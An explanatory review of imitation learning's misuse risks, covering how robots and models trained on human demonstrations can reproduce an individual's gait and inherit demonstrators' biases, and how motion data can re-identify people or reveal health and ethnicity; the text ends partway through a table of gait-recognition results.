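# Misuse Risks of Imitation Learning: Copying People's Movements and Inheriting Bias from Demonstrations

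## How imitation learning works and where it can do harm

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by copying recorded behaviour instead of by maximising a hand-written reward. Engineers use it when showing the right behaviour is easier than specifying it. The idea dates from the late 1980s, when a driving system called ALVINN learned to turn camera images into control commands. It has since spread to robotics, video games, medical treatment and text generation (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). Demonstrations remain one source of experience from which robots learn physical behaviour, alongside simulated interaction and feedback from real execution (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*).

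Imitation learning models often copy the behaviour of people, which creates two risks. A model may reproduce a particular person's movements without their consent. It may also inherit the prejudices and gaps in people's demonstrations, including differences in how the demonstrators treat people of different ethnicities.

### Demonstrations and policies

A demonstration is a recording of someone doing a task, stored as a sequence of situations and, where available, the actions taken in them. The demonstrator is the person recorded, whether or not they know about it. Training on demonstrations produces a policy, a learned rule for choosing an action based on what the system observes. In the usual notation, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy π assigns to action a in situation s.

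In *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*, for example, Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to fly a simulated drone through a forest to a target vehicle. Each of their 200 demonstrations stored camera images, depth images and motion-sensor readings (the situation), along with the pilot's joystick commands (the action). Unusually, each one also stored where on the screen the pilot was looking.

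Many recordings don't include the actions that produced the movement. A video of someone walking, for example, shows where the legs went but not what the muscles did. Some methods estimate the missing actions. *Imitation Learning via Simultaneous Optimization of Policies and Auxiliary Trajectories* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses only recorded positions and velocities. It fits a smooth curve close to the recorded path, calculates the accelerations along it, and treats those as the actions. Other methods learn from third-person video, so in principle a person can become a demonstrator by walking past a camera.

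In technical papers, the demonstrator is often a computer program. In *Learn to Teach*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) taught a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, from a single trajectory produced by another trained program. Such a recording exposes nobody, so anyone judging a policy should first ask where its demonstrations came from.

### Four training objectives

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised prediction: given the situation, predict the demonstrator's action. Training adjusts the policy to make this loss as small as possible, with the sum running over every recorded pair of situation and action:

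−Σ log π(a|s)

If the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.1 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss is lower when the policy gives a higher probability to whatever the demonstrator did. It has no term for whether the action was wise or fair, so a step taken to avoid a spill counts the same as one taken out of habit.

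The loss also covers only the situations that demonstrators met. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, point out that it does not account for where the policy's own actions will lead. A small mistake can put the system in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes a larger one. Xie and colleagues restate a bound on the resulting error. If each step adds an error of at most ε and can multiply the existing error by up to L, then after t steps the gap can reach ε(1 + L + … + L^(t−1)). With L = 1.1, the gap after fifty steps can be more than a thousand times ε. That is a worst case, but plain behavioural cloning did badly in their tests. After training on 240 demonstrations, a simulated robot arm ended on average 0.89 metres from its target. With their own method, CoDE, which trains the policy on a nearby version of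 each demonstration that the policy can follow, the arm ended on average 0.01 metres away.

Copying can also fail because the demonstrator knew something that the recording leaves out. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate this with a row of doors. In a version with four doors, one opens with a code and earns 1 point. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and the other two lose 2 points each, but only the demonstrator knows which is which. The demonstrator always opens the 2-point door. The policy lacks the information to identify that door, so it learns to choose among the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It would score higher by working out the code and opening the first door.

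Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations the reward the demonstrator seems to pursue, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. The version that Wu and colleagues use alternates between adjusting the estimated reward so that the demonstrator scores higher than the current policy and adjusting the policy to score better under the new estimate. Because the policy is trained to pursue a goal and not just to copy responses, it may perform better when conditions change.

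Adversarial imitation trains two networks, a classifier and a policy, against each other. The classifier D learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy receives a reward of −log(1 − D(s,a)), where D(s,a) is the classifier's confidence that the behaviour came from the demonstrator. The reward is about 0.1 at a confidence of 0.1 and 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9. When the demonstrations show people moving, the classifier in effect scores how human the motion looks, or how much it looks like one person's motion if that person appears in all the demonstrations.

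A motion tracking policy makes a simulated or real body follow a recorded movement while staying balanced. Its reward compares the body's movement with the recording at each moment. Wu and colleagues add up three terms, for joint positions, centre of mass and pelvis orientation, and each term shrinks exponentially as the robot departs from the reference. *KinTwin* (Cotton, 2025) starts from a constant and subtracts squared errors in joint angle and velocity and a penalty for excessive effort. Robots that copy athletes rely on rewards of this kind. When the recorded body differs from the one that will copy it, engineers have to convert the movement into one the second body can make, which is called retargeting. Cotton reduces the mismatch by using eight body measurements to scale the simulated skeleton to each person.

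KinTwin closely copied the movements of 41 people who were absent from its training data, with an average joint-angle error of 0.65 degrees. That figure depends on an artificial force at the pelvis, which stands in for canes, chairs and therapists' hands. Without this force, the policy failed to complete 61 per cent of trials, compared with 4 per cent with it. The method matters for consent because the policy takes the target movement as an input, so it needed only a recording of each person, and no training on them, to copy them in simulation.

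### What a recording contains besides the task

Suppose a hospital records a porter carrying a tray of glasses down a corridor past patients and visitors, and an engineer trains a delivery robot on the recording. The recording contains the task, which is to keep the tray level and reach the far door. It also contains the porter's style, perhaps a short left step and a particular sway at each turn, and his choices about other people, such as whom he slows down for, how much room he leaves, and whom he expects to step aside.

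The engineer wants the policy to learn only the task, but human demonstrations also contain the demonstrator's way of moving and any biases in their choices. The training loss, −Σ log π(a|s), does not separate the three, because they are all recorded in the same pairs of situation (s) and action (a).

The training method affects which of the porter's habits the robot learns. A tracking reward favours style most strongly, because it rewards the robot for matching the porter's joint movements. Inverse reinforcement learning might drop his short left step but keep his choices about whom to avoid, if the reward that best explains his path includes a penalty for coming near certain people. With behavioural cloning, much depends on what the robot can observe and control. A wheeled robot can't copy the short step, but it can keep well away from one visitor and cut in front of another.

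Copying a person's style risks reproducing that particular person. Gait, the way a person walks, including rhythm, stride and posture, is a behavioural biometric, meaning a pattern of behaviour that can identify someone. A recording with no name attached may therefore still allow re-identification, the linking of that recording to the person who made it. Recognition systems are commonly measured by rank-1 accuracy, the share of trials in which the system's first guess is the right person. A robot that walks like the porter raises the same concern as the recording, and it can keep walking like him long after he has left the job. A developer could also deliberately build a mimetic model, which simulates how one specific person would behave in new situations. A mimetic model of the porter would copy his choices as well as his walk.

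A robot that copies a person's choices can inherit their bias. Suppose the porter keeps his distance from visitors of one ethnic group. Ethnicity is a protected attribute, a characteristic (like sex, age or disability) on which the law restricts unequal treatment. His recordings are then ethnically sensitive data, meaning demonstrations that reveal ethnicity or in which behaviour differs with the ethnicity of the people involved. Deleting an ethnicity label would do little if the camera still shows a proxy, an unprotected feature that correlates with a protected attribute, such as a style of dress. How strongly the habit carries over depends on how often it occurs in the data and on what the robot observes. Gaps in the data also matter, because if nobody in a wheelchair came down the corridor during recording, the policy has no example of how to pass a wheelchair user.

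A remedy for one risk can leave the other unchanged. Replacing the porter's skeleton with a standard one would disguise his walk but keep every swerve, including any that reflect prejudice. Recording fifty porters would dilute one man's prejudices but not the ones they share, and fifty people's permission would then matter.

### Warnings in the research literature

Researchers have often described these risks in the impact sections of technical papers, short passages near the end about how the work might affect society. Jarrett and colleagues wrote one in 2020 after testing their method, which learns entirely from stored records, on the treatment histories of intensive-care patients. They wrote that any imitation method risks "internalizing any existing human biases that may be implicit in the demonstrations", and they named education, insurance and law enforcement as further areas of use.

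They did not test for such biases, and their scoring would not have exposed any. They had no independent measure of good treatment, so they counted how often the policy made the same choice as the clinicians, which it did for 89 per cent of ventilator decisions. If the clinicians had undertreated some group, the policy would have scored higher for undertreating that group too.

Weihs and colleagues went further, writing that agents trained on human supervision "will inevitably reproduce any (potentially harmful) biases of these humans". Their paper first appeared in 2020, though this passage may be later. "Inevitably" goes beyond their evidence. Their method, ADVISOR, combines imitation with an ordinary reward and relies on imitation mainly where the learner can reliably predict the teacher's action. In one grid world, where the teacher was a program that gave random instructions near the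 goal, pure imitation scored 0.02 out of 1 and ADVISOR scored 0.94. In a second grid world, ADVISOR scored only 0.31. So a separate reward can help a policy avoid copying a bad teacher. Prejudice is a harder case than random noise, though, because a consistent prejudice is easy to predict if its triggers are visible, and ADVISOR would then tend to imitate it.

In 2021 Bera and colleagues warned that their agent would replicate the action and gaze patterns in its training data, and they recommended collecting data from a diverse pool of people. They had some evidence that it copied gaze, because the trained model reproduced four gaze patterns, including a glance to the side before a turn and a fixed stare at the vehicle on final approach. They showed these patterns in sample frames but did not count them. Most pilots may well look around in the same way, so the patterns do not prove that the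 model copied an individual. Bera and colleagues treated the copying as a problem of bias and did not raise privacy. They also found that adding gaze raised the rate of completed flights from 17 to 31 per cent, which gives developers a reason to record more of what demonstrators do.

In three sentences on the subject, also from 2021, Xie and colleagues wrote that demonstration data may contain biases, that policies can learn them, and that developers should take more care to detect and remove them, but they did not say how. This is difficult partly because "bias" has a second meaning in this field. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the word for what an unskilled demonstrator brings into a dataset, and they describe a cleaning method that gives less weight to actions to which an earlier policy assigned a low probability. Such a method would tend to keep a prejudice that most demonstrators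 share, because actions that reflect it would be probable.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues warned that inverse reinforcement learning could threaten privacy by inferring a person's intentions and preferences, which an attacker could use to write convincing phishing messages. They added that models of how specific demographic groups behave could lead to discrimination. Their experiments involved only simulated robots and did not test either risk.

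Cotton wrote in 2025 that technology like his could be used to infer private information about a person's health from video without consent. This warning is better supported than the others, because most of the 467 people in his dataset had a movement impairment and the simulated bodies reproduced revealing details, such as the weaker push-off from a prosthetic leg. He did not test whether an outsider could diagnose someone from this output. He also saw a fairness benefit, because most earlier work on copying human movement had used training data only from able-bodied people.

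The paper checklist for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, includes a question about societal impact. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, answered "NA" and explained that they expected no societal impacts. That is a reasonable answer for a set of computer-generated mazes with no people in the data. But the guidance beside the question mentions surveillance, privacy and unfair treatment of specific groups, and another item covers consent from people whose material is used.

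One of their findings is still relevant to copying. In MountainCar, a standard test in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, they replayed a single recorded sequence of actions from 100 different starts and passed the usual threshold for solving the task. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned the task rather than memorised the demonstration.

None of these seven papers mentions gait copying or ethnically sensitive data in its impact statement. Cotton's remark about health comes closest to gait copying, and the remark about demographic groups by Wu and colleagues comes closest to ethnically sensitive data. Seven papers are a small sample of a large field, so a more explicit statement may exist elsewhere. Six of the papers warn of harm, mostly in a few sentences, but none measured it. Nobody in these studies trained a policy on a prejudiced demonstrator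 and counted whom it treated worse, or asked observers to identify a real person from a policy's walk.

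## Judging what recorded movement reveals about a person

Suppose the hospital removes the porter's name from the recording and blurs his face before passing it to the engineer. The recording is still personal data in substance if someone could link it back to him, or if it gives away something private about him, such as a bad hip. (The law may draw the line elsewhere, which matters when the hospital asks his permission.)

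### How a system recognises someone by their movement

Recognizing people by their movement begins with features, which are numbers that describe how a body moves over time. They can come from video, wearable sensors, or motion capture, in which cameras follow markers attached to the body. *Understanding Person Identification through Gait* (2022) reports high recognition rates even from simple measures of position, velocity and acceleration. Deleting the video and keeping the joint data therefore does not make a dataset anonymous.

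A common feature for video is the gait energy image, which Zhang, Wang and Bhanu, in *Ethnicity Classification Based on Gait Using Multi-view Fusion*, computed from people walking indoors. They cut the walker's outline out of each frame, scaled all the outlines to the same height, and averaged them over one gait cycle of N frames:

G(x,y) = (1/N) Σ B_t(x,y)

Here B_t(x,y) is 1 if the point (x,y) lies inside the outline in frame t, and 0 otherwise. A point on the trunk scores close to 1, while a point that a swinging leg covers in a quarter of the frames scores 0.25. The image reflects body shape as well as movement, because a broad person has a broad outline even when standing still.

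Many systems then turn the features into an embedding, a list of numbers that sums up a recording. Training adjusts the calculation until recordings of the same person get similar numbers and recordings of different people get different ones. The system then identifies the person in an unknown recording by finding the nearest known one. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the porter at (0.3, 0.8) and a colleague at (0.9, 0.1). An unnamed recording at (0.2, 0.9) is 0.14 from the porter and 1.06 from the colleague, so the system names the porter. It would name him even if the recording showed a third person, unless its designers had set a maximum distance for a match that was below 0.14.

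Other systems use a classifier trained to output a name directly, without an embedding. Either way, naming the person in a recording requires another recording already labeled with that person's name. Without a labeled recording, an embedding can still suggest that two unnamed recordings came from the same person.

Distance and blocked views make it harder to recognize people by camera. Ibragimov and Ragan (2026) point out in *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* that virtual reality (VR) equipment largely avoids these problems because its sensors sit on or near the body. The same is true of a motion-capture suit worn by a demonstrator.

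### Picking one player out of 55,541

The largest of the experiments with full published details used Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks with two virtual swords. Many players upload recordings of their head and hand movements to a public leaderboard to prove their scores. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, obtained 2.7 million of these recordings from 55,541 players.

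For each block, the researchers took the second before the cut and the second after it. In every frame, the head and each hand had three numbers for position and four for orientation. They summarised each number over each second by its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, which gave 3 × 7 × 5 = 105 features per second. With 22 more about the block and the cut, each two-second sample had 232 features. They trained classifiers on 150 samples from each player, or five minutes of movement, and tested them on separate sessions, almost always from a different day.

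The system's first guess was correct for 94.33 per cent of players when it had 100 seconds of new movement, 92.78 per cent with one minute, 73.20 per cent with ten seconds and 48.45 per cent with a single two-second sample. A short clip can therefore be enough to identify someone if the attacker already has several minutes of the same person doing the same thing.

Body size explains only part of this result. The eight most useful features mostly reflected height and arm length. Nair and colleagues estimated that these features carried about 12 bits of information, enough to tell apart some 4,000 people, but picking one person out of 55,541 takes almost 16 bits. Across the whole model, fixed body measurements accounted for 22.9 per cent of the performance and movement for 73.9 per cent.

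The system identified more than 99.5 per cent of players who had uploaded at least 100 recordings, but did markedly worse on those who had uploaded five or fewer. Every player supplied the same number of training samples, so the researchers attribute the difference to muscle memory built through practice. If they are right, the skilled people developers most want as demonstrators may also be the easiest to recognise.

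However, all the players were doing the same activity, so the experiment does not show that someone could recognise a Beat Saber player from the way she stacks boxes.

### Recognising who operated a robot

Many robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person moves the robot through a controller. The data may contain no image of the operator, but Yan, Huang and colleagues (2020) recognised operators from their control motions in *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models*. Their purpose was security, since a surgical robot that can recognise its surgeon's movements could detect an intruder who takes over during an operation.

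They split each task into gestures, such as pushing a needle through tissue, and trained a separate hidden Markov model for each operator on each gesture. This kind of model treats a movement as a series of hidden stages, each with its own typical range of measurements. To identify an operator, the system slid a short window along a new recording and picked the operator whose models gave the movements in that window the highest probability.

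Researchers tested whether a model could identify people from their movements in JIGSAWS, a set of recordings of eight people practising surgical tasks on a da Vinci robot. They used only the operators with five complete trials of a task, training on four trials and testing on the fifth. From one second of suturing, the model identified the right person among seven operators 92.8 per cent of the time. In a separate VR experiment, ten people moved a ring between pegs, and accuracy was 70 per cent from one second of movement and 80 per cent from five.

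This matters for imitation learning because control motions are the actions that behavioural cloning learns to predict. Deleting the camera images would not remove them. But the groups were tiny, and each person's VR recordings came from a single day, so the system may have partly recognised that day's habits. The test windows also overlapped almost completely, so thousands of them are equivalent to far fewer independent tests.

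Zhan and Moore (2025), in *Agentic Surgical AI*, also used JIGSAWS to train a model that predicts a surgeon's gestures using an embedding for each surgeon. They report that an attack on their most detailed embeddings succeeded almost perfectly, which they take as a sign that the model leaks identity. But the attack only had to distinguish real surgeons' embeddings from synthetic ones, not one surgeon from another. Against their simplest embeddings, the attack was 88.9 per cent accurate but identified none of the real ones. That result is consistent with labelling every embedding synthetic in a test where eight in nine were.

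### Why the number of candidates matters

An accuracy figure means little without the number of people the system had to choose from. *SoK*, a review of motion privacy (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a system that is right half the time. That is no better than chance with two candidates, but about 27,500 times better than chance with 55,000, where a random guess is right about 0.0018 per cent of the time (1 ÷ 55,000).

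| Recording | Candidates | Length | Rank-1 accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Saber (Nair and colleagues) | 55,541 | 2 seconds | 48.5% | 0.0018% |
| Beat Saber (Nair and colleagues) | 55,541 | 100 seconds | 94.3% | 0.0018% |
| Ring and pegs in VR (Yan and colleagues) | 10 | 1 second | 70.1% | 10% |
| Suturing (Yan and colleagues) | 7 | 1 second | 92.8% | 14.3% |
| Knot tying (Yan and colleagues) | 5 | 1 second | 81.1% | 20% |
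| Needle passing (Yan and colleagues) | 2 | 1 second | 91.8% | 50% |

The needle-passing and suturing results look similar, but the needle-passing system only had to choose between two people. The 48.5 per cent for Beat Saber is the lowest accuracy in the table, but compared with chance it is far more impressive than any of the surgical results.

Comparisons across the field have the same problem. Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of privacy protection, which had between 4 and 56,082 participants, with a median of 61. They recommend reporting accuracy for several group sizes drawn from the same data, but found only one paper that did.

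The number of people who could plausibly have made a recording matters most to someone who holds a dataset. Outside knowledge can shrink that number quickly. If an attacker knows that the porter's recording comes from one hospital's night shift, and four porters work nights there, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Building a system to tell those four people apart is also much easier than building one to search 55,541. Conversely, a system that can distinguish seven surgeons might be useless for finding one surgeon among all those in a country.

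### What else movement can reveal

Ibragimov and colleagues examined 134 papers on motion privacy in extended reality, a term that covers virtual and augmented reality. They sort what an attacker could infer into five kinds:

- identity, including whether two accounts belong to the same person
- demographic characteristics, such as age, sex, race and income
- health and physiology, such as impairments and heart rate
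- mental and emotional states, such as stress and attention
- behaviour, intentions and preferences, such as interest in a product

Of the 134 papers, 62 dealt mainly with attacks, and 49 of those studied recognition. Only eight looked at health and eight at demographics. Forty included head movement and just three included full-body motion, so this literature gives little direct guidance on whole-body recordings of the kind used to train walking robots. Research on gait fills part of the gap. *Understanding Person Identification through Gait* lists identity, sex and age among the things researchers have inferred from a person's walk.

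To turn a system that identifies people by their movements into one that infers something else about them, an attacker can often keep the same features and learning method and replace only the names in the training data with other labels, such as diagnoses. A dataset that pairs movement with a health questionnaire is enough to train such a system, which the attacker could then use on people who never filled in the questionnaire.

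For *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players, turned 50 of their attributes into two-way choices, and trained a neural network to predict each one from head and hand motion. They tested it on players whose recordings were not used in training, with equal numbers in each of the two categories, so chance accuracy was 50 per cent. After averaging the predictions over a player's recordings, typically 100, the network was right 86.7 per cent of the time for height, 78.3 per cent for age and 63.0 per cent for sex. It beat chance on 41 of the 50 attributes at the 5 per cent significance level. Two or three of the 50 would be expected to do so by luck, so the weakest results, such as 58 per cent for political orientation, deserve little confidence.

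The health results were also modest: the network was right 62 per cent of the time about whether a player had ever been diagnosed with a physical disability or health condition, and 63 per cent for a mental one. Outside a balanced test, such a system would mostly raise false alarms. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 had a disability, and the system was right about 62 per cent of those with and without one, it would correctly flag 62 people and wrongly flag 342. Only about 15 per cent of those it flagged would have a disability. Whole-body recordings may reveal more, since a headset and two hand controllers could easily miss signs like the prosthetic push-off in Cotton's simulations.

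### Can movement reveal ethnicity?

In the same survey, Nair and colleagues predicted which of two ethnic groupings a player belonged to with 70.0 per cent accuracy (42 of 60 tests). With so few tests, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 80 per cent. Accuracy from a single recording was 59.7 per cent.

The network may have inferred ethnicity from other differences between players rather than from a way of moving. It also correctly identified a player's country 81.7 per cent of the time, height 86.7 per cent and headset 76.7 per cent, and any of these could act as a proxy for ethnicity. Ruling them out would have required comparing players of different ethnicities who lived in the same country, were of similar height and used the same equipment, which the researchers did not do. They acknowledge that hidden correlations may explain some of their results.

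In the identification study by Nair and colleagues, the system recognised over 99 per cent of players from Japan and South Korea. They suggest that playing style may differ between cultures, but players in those countries might also practise more.

In 2010, Zhang and colleagues tested whether ethnicity can be identified from the way people walk. They filmed 26 people from China and Korea and 10 from Venezuela, each walking the same indoor course five times in front of the same cameras, so location and equipment cannot easily explain the result. Their best method combined seven camera angles and correctly classified 152 of the 180 walks (84.4 per cent). Always answering "East Asian" would have been correct for 130 walks (72.2 per cent), because most of the walkers were East Asian. Using the best single camera angle, they classified 134 correctly.

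Even that margin is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the number of features that scored highest on the same walkers they were testing. Body shape could also explain the result. Scaling the outlines removed differences in height but not build, and an outline can also include clothes and hair. A related experiment, *Ethnicity classification based on a hierarchical fusion*, reached over 95 per cent with 22 people, but it used the face whenever gait was inconclusive.

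Combining existing datasets would not easily solve the problem of small samples. *Trait of Gait* (2019), a survey of gait recognition, lists ethnic differences among the field's least explored questions and notes that one major collection consists of Chinese walkers while another is largely American. A classifier trained on both to predict ethnicity could score well by recognising the camera or the floor in each collection, without learning anything about how people walk.

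Laboratory measurements offer better control because researchers can fix walking speed, which rules it out as an explanation for differences in gait. URochester Medicine's *Coordination and Optimization of Human Movement* describes differences in gait between racial groups walking at set speeds, with sex also playing a part. *Factors contributing to racial differences in gait mechanics differ by sex* (2021) examined whether body measurements, strength and health could explain such differences between African Americans and white Americans. Its 92 participants, aged 18 to 30, walked at 1.35 and 1.6 metres per second. A difference between group averages does not mean that anyone can reliably classify an individual, because the groups can still overlap heavily.

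There is evidence that software can sometimes guess ethnicity from motion data better than chance, but these studies offer no good evidence that it does so from movement alone. This distinction matters less for privacy than for science, because a player still loses control of the information if someone guesses her ethnicity from her height and headset.

### Questions to ask of a dataset

*HABIT* (2026), a public dataset for training robots to work around people, shows why removing obvious identifiers does not rule out identification. It blurs every participant's face, which goes beyond what the consent form required. It leaves the body visible because it treats silhouette, clothing and gesture as the main things a robot can learn from. Gait recognition can also use those signals.

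Anyone holding a dataset like this can work through the following questions.

- Did a person make these movements, or did a program generate all of them without using human recordings?
- What does each recording contain? Check joint angles, controller movements and forces as well as video.
- How much is there of each person? Several minutes of a practised movement, spread over different days, gives an attacker much more to work with than one short clip.
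- Who could have made the recording? Count the candidates after allowing for anything that the files or their description give away, such as the site, the date, the shift or the job.
- Where else do these people's movements exist under their names? Look for public videos, game leaderboards, other datasets from the same laboratory and the developer's own records. Ibragimov and Ragan report that more than 100,000 players have uploaded motion recordings to one leaderboard, where anyone can download them.
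- What does being in the dataset reveal? If every demonstrator was a patient at a stroke clinic, identifying one of them also reveals a diagnosis.
- How well does recognition work on this data? Train a system on some days and test it on others, then report its accuracy for several group sizes beside the chance level. For ethnicity or health, compare the result with always guessing the larger group, and check whether it survives when body size, location and equipment are the same.

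If only a few people could be in a dataset and named recordings of them exist, it is safer to treat the dataset as personal data without waiting to test whether they can be recognized. Failing to recognize them is only weak reassurance, because someone else may have a better method or a longer recording of the same person.

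## Testing whether a model reproduces a particular person's movements

An engineer can check in three ways whether a robot trained on the porter's recording still moves like him. She can measure how far its joints stray from the movement it is supposed to follow, ask people who know the porter whom it reminds them of, or run a gait recogniser on its walk and see whose gait it matches. A robot can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so a claim that it "reproduces" someone's movements means little unless the developer says which test they used.

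### From a video to a moving robot

In 2025 a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 metres tall, performed Cristiano Ronaldo's spinning goal celebration, LeBron James's "Silencer" celebration and Kobe Bryant's fadeaway jump shot. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe the steps behind these performances in *ASAP*. They did not measure how each step affects a person's individual traits, but much of that can be inferred from what each step passes to the next.

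Software first turns the video into a moving 3D body model, with a pose for every moment and a set of numbers for body shape. This removes the face and clothes but preserves timing, posture, stride and body proportions, apart from estimation errors. Cotton puts the error of his multi-camera system at 10 to 15 millimetres, and a single camera provides less information.

A simulated body then tries to copy the estimated movement, and the team keeps only the movements the body can copy. This removes physically impossible estimates, but it could also remove a real but unusual walk. In KinTwin, the simulated bodies failed to finish 15 trials, three of which came from one child who leaned far forward on a rolling walker.

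The next step is retargeting, in which software adjusts the body-shape numbers until the human model resembles the robot, then matches the positions of 12 body parts. This removes the person's height, build and limb proportions. It can preserve the rhythm of their walk, their posture and any difference between left and right, as long as the robot has the joints to reproduce them. This G1 had 23 working joints and fixed wrists, so it could not reproduce a habit of flicking the hand.

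In simulated training, the policy follows a clock that runs from the start of the clip to the end, which preserves the performer's timing. The policy loses reward for slipping feet, badly angled feet and abrupt changes in action. Those penalties keep the robot upright, but they may also remove a shuffle or a dragging heel from the performer's gait.

Finally, the real robot's motors and joints do not behave exactly like the simulated ones. Gao and colleagues recorded the robot's own attempts, trained a second model to account for the mismatch, and used that model to retrain the policy. When they compared two simulators, the mismatch was largest at the ankles and knees, which are very important for walking. Collecting the data strained the hardware, and two robots broke.

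### What a low tracking error means

Gao and colleagues measure the average distance between where the robot's joints are and where they should be:

E = (1/J) Σ ‖p_j − r_j‖

Here J is the number of joints, p_j is the position of joint j, and r_j is its position in the reference movement. The error is measured both with and without the robot's drift across the floor. On a kick, retraining cut the error from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres with drift and from 43.5 to 40.1 without. On the Silencer, it fell from 159 to 112 millimetres with drift and from 55.3 to 47.5 without. These reductions of 8 to 30 per cent are well short of the "up to 52.7%" in the paper's conclusion.

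This calculation compares the robot's movement with the retargeted movement, so it does not count anything that retargeting removed as an error. The team also shot its own videos and does not say who performed the stars' moves, so the robot may have copied someone imitating Ronaldo rather than Ronaldo himself.

A robot with a lower error can even be a worse likeness of the person. Suppose the porter's left step is 30 millimetres shorter than his right. A robot that puts both feet down 40 millimetres too far forward every time keeps that difference. If a robot instead lengthens the left step by 15 millimetres and shortens the right by 15, it never misses by more than 15 millimetres, but its steps are equal and the difference is lost.

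The choice of reference can also make a method look better than it is. *MimicX* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated G1 on four movements taken from video and cut the average tracking error by 25.7 per cent compared with ordinary continued training. For the dance and the kung fu sequence, however, it measured its own method against a repaired reference, which may be easier to follow without being any closer to the person in the video. The results also show that the whole process, from video to simulated movement, remains difficult in late 2026. The tennis swing ran to the end in all nine evaluations, but football juggling, dance and kung fu never did.

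KinTwin keeps more of what is particular to each person because it scales the simulated body to each patient. Cotton reports a stride-length error of 20 millimetres, measured against a walkway that senses footsteps. A version driven by simulated muscles was less accurate, with an average joint-angle error of 1.68 degrees instead of 0.65, but it still copied a stroke survivor's reduced bend in one knee.

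Timing was less accurate. The simulated foot's contact with the ground was off by 80 milliseconds, which Cotton considers good enough to divide a walk into cycles but probably not to measure how long a patient spends in each phase. Rhythm is part of gait, so a joint error of less than a degree does not guarantee that the simulation reproduced the whole gait. Cotton also did not test whether anyone could recognise the patients, and a robot with limbs of fixed length could not match their proportions.

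### Recognition by human viewers

In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) had a G1 perform the Charleston, a moonwalk and an elderly-style walk. They penalised only exceeding joint limits, jerky actions and self-collision during training, which leaves more room for odd ways of moving than ASAP's longer list of penalties. They describe the results as "instantly recognizable to casual observers", but they report no study testing whether observers could recognise them.

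Even if they are right, a viewer who recognises the moonwalk or an elderly-style walk has identified a dance or a type of walker, not the person who wore the motion-capture suit.

Signature moves blur this distinction. Lindahl (2025), in *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility*, describes Ronaldo's routine as a run to the sideline, a leap with a half turn, and a landing with arms outstretched. Anyone who performs that sequence may bring Ronaldo to mind, whatever their own gait. A robot can therefore evoke a famous person even if it tracks his movements poorly and reproduces nothing of how he walks. heise online's *ASAP* reports that the researchers admit their robot still looks somewhat awkward, because it has far fewer moving parts than a human body.

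That may be enough for entertainment. Lindahl writes that the team is exploring humanoids as amusement-park characters, where recognition could be the aim. Whether an athlete has any rights over such a move is a separate question. The porter has no famous move, so people could recognise him in the robot only by how he ordinarily moves.

### Gait recognisers and generated video

The most detailed evidence on gait recognisers comes from generated video, not robots. *Is Visual Realism Enough?* (DeAndres-Tame, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that animate a still picture. Each takes a reference image, which sets the person's appearance, and a driving video, which sets their movement. AnimateAnyone and UniAnimate receive the movement as a stick figure, MTVCrafter as three-dimensional joint positions, and MagicAnimate as a map of the body's surface.

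The researchers took 250 people from each of two datasets. SUSTech1K was recorded in controlled conditions, while CCGR-MINI has difficult camera angles and changes of clothing and carried objects. None of these people appeared in the animation models' training data. The team generated 16,000 videos in all and gave them to four recognisers. BigGait works from colour video, DeepGaitV2 from outlines, SkeletonGait from joint positions, and SkeletonGait++ from both outlines and joints.

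In the restoration task, a model animates a picture of someone with that person's own movement, and the recogniser should identify them. The baseline set-up uses the first frame of the driving video as the picture, while the off-pose set-up uses a picture showing a different pose. Both use SUSTech1K. The "in the wild" set-up repeats the baseline with CCGR-MINI. The table gives rank-1 accuracy in per cent.

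| Recogniser | Set-up | Real video | AnimateAnyone | UniAnimate | MTVCrafter | MagicAnimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGait | Baseline | 96.3 | 87.5 | 84.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| BigGait | Off-pose | 96.3 | 87.6 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 70.9 |
| BigGait | In the wild | 22.6 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| SkeletonGait++ | Baseline | 95.0 | 32.1 | 38.9 | 43.4 | 69.8 |
| SkeletonGait++ | Off-pose | 95.0 | 20.0 | 31.7 | 29.2 | 64.1 |
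| SkeletonGait++ | In the wild | 21.3 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| DeepGaitV2 | Baseline | 89.8 | 26.7 | 35.5 | 32.9 | 58.9 |
| DeepGaitV2 | Off-pose | 89.8 | 20.0 | 28.1 | 22.2 | 56.7 |
| DeepGaitV2 | In the wild | 20.5 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| SkeletonGait | Baseline | 88.0 | 14.1 | 35.4 | 15.9 | 54.5 |
| SkeletonGait | Off-pose | 88.0 | 14.3 | 34.8 | 10.0 | 50.2 |
| SkeletonGait | In the wild | 5.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

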